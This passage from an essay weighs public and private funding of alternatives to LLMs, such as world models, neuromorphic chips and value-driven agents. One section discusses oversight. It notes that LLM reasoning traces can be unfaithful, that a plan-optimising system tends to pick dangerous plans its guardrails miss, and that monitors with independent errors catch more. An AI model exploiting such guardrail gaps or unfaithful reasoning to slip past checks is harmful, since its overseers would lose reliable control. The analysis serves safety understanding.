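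The same thing could be happening again. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers may hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. But specialised chips also speed up the approaches they suit. Some neglected ideas are bad, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

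In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) gives examples that seem to weigh against funding several approaches. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, programs built on researchers' own understanding of the problem eventually lost to general methods that used far more computing power. Sutton calls the effort spent on the earlier programs in speech and games "a colossal waste" of researchers' time.

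Sutton's lesson is a good reason to be wary of alternatives that depend on hand-built knowledge, such as Zhang Yaqin's proposal to connect LLMs to knowledge graphs. It is a weaker objection to world models that learn from video and search for plans, because learning and search are the two methods he recommends. It also doesn't favour putting all the funding into the most popular approach, since most computer chess researchers were working on the methods that lost.

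Sutton's speech example suggests that it is sensible to fund rival approaches and compare them on the same task, because the funder then doesn't have to guess in advance which is best. In the 1970s, DARPA sponsored a competition in which newer systems that relied on statistics beat ones that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

### Are solar panels a good comparison?

CSET's comparison with solar panels is less helpful, because progress on a working product is fairly predictable and easy to measure. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time total production has doubled, and buyers could compare panels by how much electricity they got for their money. There is no similar way to measure how close a spiking network or a simulated child is to AGI.

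In solar power, some of the best-known bets on alternatives to ordinary silicon panels failed. The American company Solyndra made panels with an unusual design and received a $535 million federal loan guarantee. It went bankrupt in 2011, partly because silicon panels had become so cheap. LLMs are the closest match to silicon panels in AI today, because they already work and keep getting cheaper.

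### Will AI find the alternatives anyway?

AI agents may soon do much of the search for new designs, which would reduce the value of starting early. Suppose an alternative needs ten years of research, and in three years agents will make that research ten times as fast. If people start now, seven years of work will remain when the agents take over, and the project will finish after 3.7 years. If they wait for the agents, it will finish after four years, so three years of human work would bring the result forward by less than four months.

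This calculation assumes that agents can speed up all the work. But they can't make a robot arm wear out faster in a durability test or a child grow up sooner in a study of how children learn, so starting such work early is still valuable. Agents may also make early tests so cheap that funders can try dozens of ideas instead of three.

Another problem is that the alternatives may need as much computing power as LLMs. In the portfolio example, $1 billion buys half of an approach's maximum chance of success. If the alternatives needed $10 billion to get that far, spending $1 billion on each would give a total chance of 45.3%, slightly worse than putting everything into LLMs.

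Funders can reduce this risk by running small experiments first and expanding only the approaches that improve predictably, as RoboJEPA did in Meta's tests. But funders following this rule in 1990 might have rejected neural networks, because computers were too slow for researchers to find out what larger networks could do. Funders should be more willing to refuse an expensive expansion than to close a small research group.

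### Would a second route to AGI be safer?

The portfolio example treats a higher chance of AGI as a benefit. People who think the world is unprepared for AGI may see it as a drawback, because a second route could bring AGI sooner. Safety researchers would also have to study two kinds of system, and many of their methods for LLMs might not work on the other kind. For example, they can read an LLM's written reasoning, although it isn't always an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. They couldn't read a JEPA's predictions in the same way, because those are lists of numbers.

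A second route could still be worthwhile if it led to safer systems. LeCun calls LLMs "intrinsically unsafe", according to The Decoder's *Meta's LeCun says students interested in next-gen AI shouldn't bother with LLMs*. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that AI should be safe by design instead of through fine-tuning. His design, shown in LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, gives each plan a score, which in simple form is:

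total cost = task cost + guardrail costs

The planner searches for the plan with the lowest total penalty. If a robot came too close to people, engineers could raise the guardrail penalty for doing so without retraining its world model. This is an advantage over fine-tuning an LLM, where teaching one rule can change other behaviour.

However, a planner that searches for the quickest plan also tends to pick dangerous plans that its guardrails have missed. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans, 500 of them dangerous, and the guardrail misses 1% of the dangerous ones. About five dangerous plans will look safe, and if dangerous plans are usually quicker, the planner will probably choose one of those five. A guardrail that catches 99% of dangerous plans could therefore fail in most of the robot's decisions.

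Zhu Songchun's value-driven agents would face the same problem if their values were slightly wrong. Hannas and colleagues cite a study in which an LLM responded differently to the same ethical dilemma in different languages, but they don't report a similar test of Zhu's agents. Safety also depends on whose values an agent has, since an agent that perfectly followed the Communist Party's values could still be dangerous to the Party's critics.

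Systems with different designs may be better at checking each other than similar ones. If an LLM and a world model each miss 10% of dangerous plans, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% will get past both. If they miss the same plans, the second check adds nothing. Developers would also have to combine the systems, which they may not do if the designs come from competing companies.

### Who should fund what?

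Governments have a stronger reason than companies to fund alternatives, because companies already spend so much on LLMs. In the portfolio example, suppose companies have put $10 billion into LLMs and nothing into the alternatives, and a government has $1 billion to add. Spending it on LLMs would raise the chance of success by 0.4 points, while dividing it among the three alternatives would raise it by 4 points. Even if the alternatives needed ten times as much money to make the same progress, the $1 billion would add about 0.5 points, slightly more than if it were spent on LLMs.

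Public money is especially useful for results that many groups can share, such as robot data, brain maps and experimental chips. A company has little reason to pay for something its rivals can use for free. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that most American interest in embodied AI seems to be in the private sector, so publicly funded robot data could help smaller groups take part. Hooker thinks hardware without an immediate commercial use will be the hardest to fund, and that it needs sustained support from both public and private sources. Hannas and colleagues recommend replacing the LLM monoculture. Filling these funding gaps is a smaller job, and a government could do it without trying to match what companies spend on LLMs.

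Companies are best placed to expand an approach once it shows promise, because they have the chips and engineers. Investors can also be willing to wait for results, and they gave LeCun's company over $1 billion when it had no product. But they expect to own something valuable if it succeeds, so they are less likely to support work that anyone can copy.

Universities can't compete in training the largest LLMs. LeCun told young developers in 2024 that LLMs were in the hands of large companies and "there's nothing you can bring to the table", as VentureBeat's *AI pioneer LeCun to next-gen AI builders* reports. In Shaastra's interview *The future of AI is not LLMs*, he said that working on LLMs was fine for people who needed to build applications, but he advised graduate students against it. LeCun benefits if more people work on his approach, but the advice makes sense even if he is wrong about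 LLMs, because a student's work is more likely to make a difference in a field without thousands of well-paid researchers.

The advice goes too far if it means that universities should stop studying LLMs altogether. Academics don't need to train a leading model to test companies' claims, look for safety problems or explain why models fail. In his slides, LeCun also tells researchers to abandon generative models, probabilistic models and most reinforcement learning. He mentions more than 1,300 papers on JEPA, so his own approach is no longer very neglected. If every university followed his whole list, academic research could also become concentrated on a single approach.

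Universities are better suited to ideas that are too strange or too far from a product for companies. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers design algorithms for hardware that isn't widely available yet, which could also create demand for that hardware. A small team could do this for neuromorphic chips by simulating them on ordinary computers, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading LLM.
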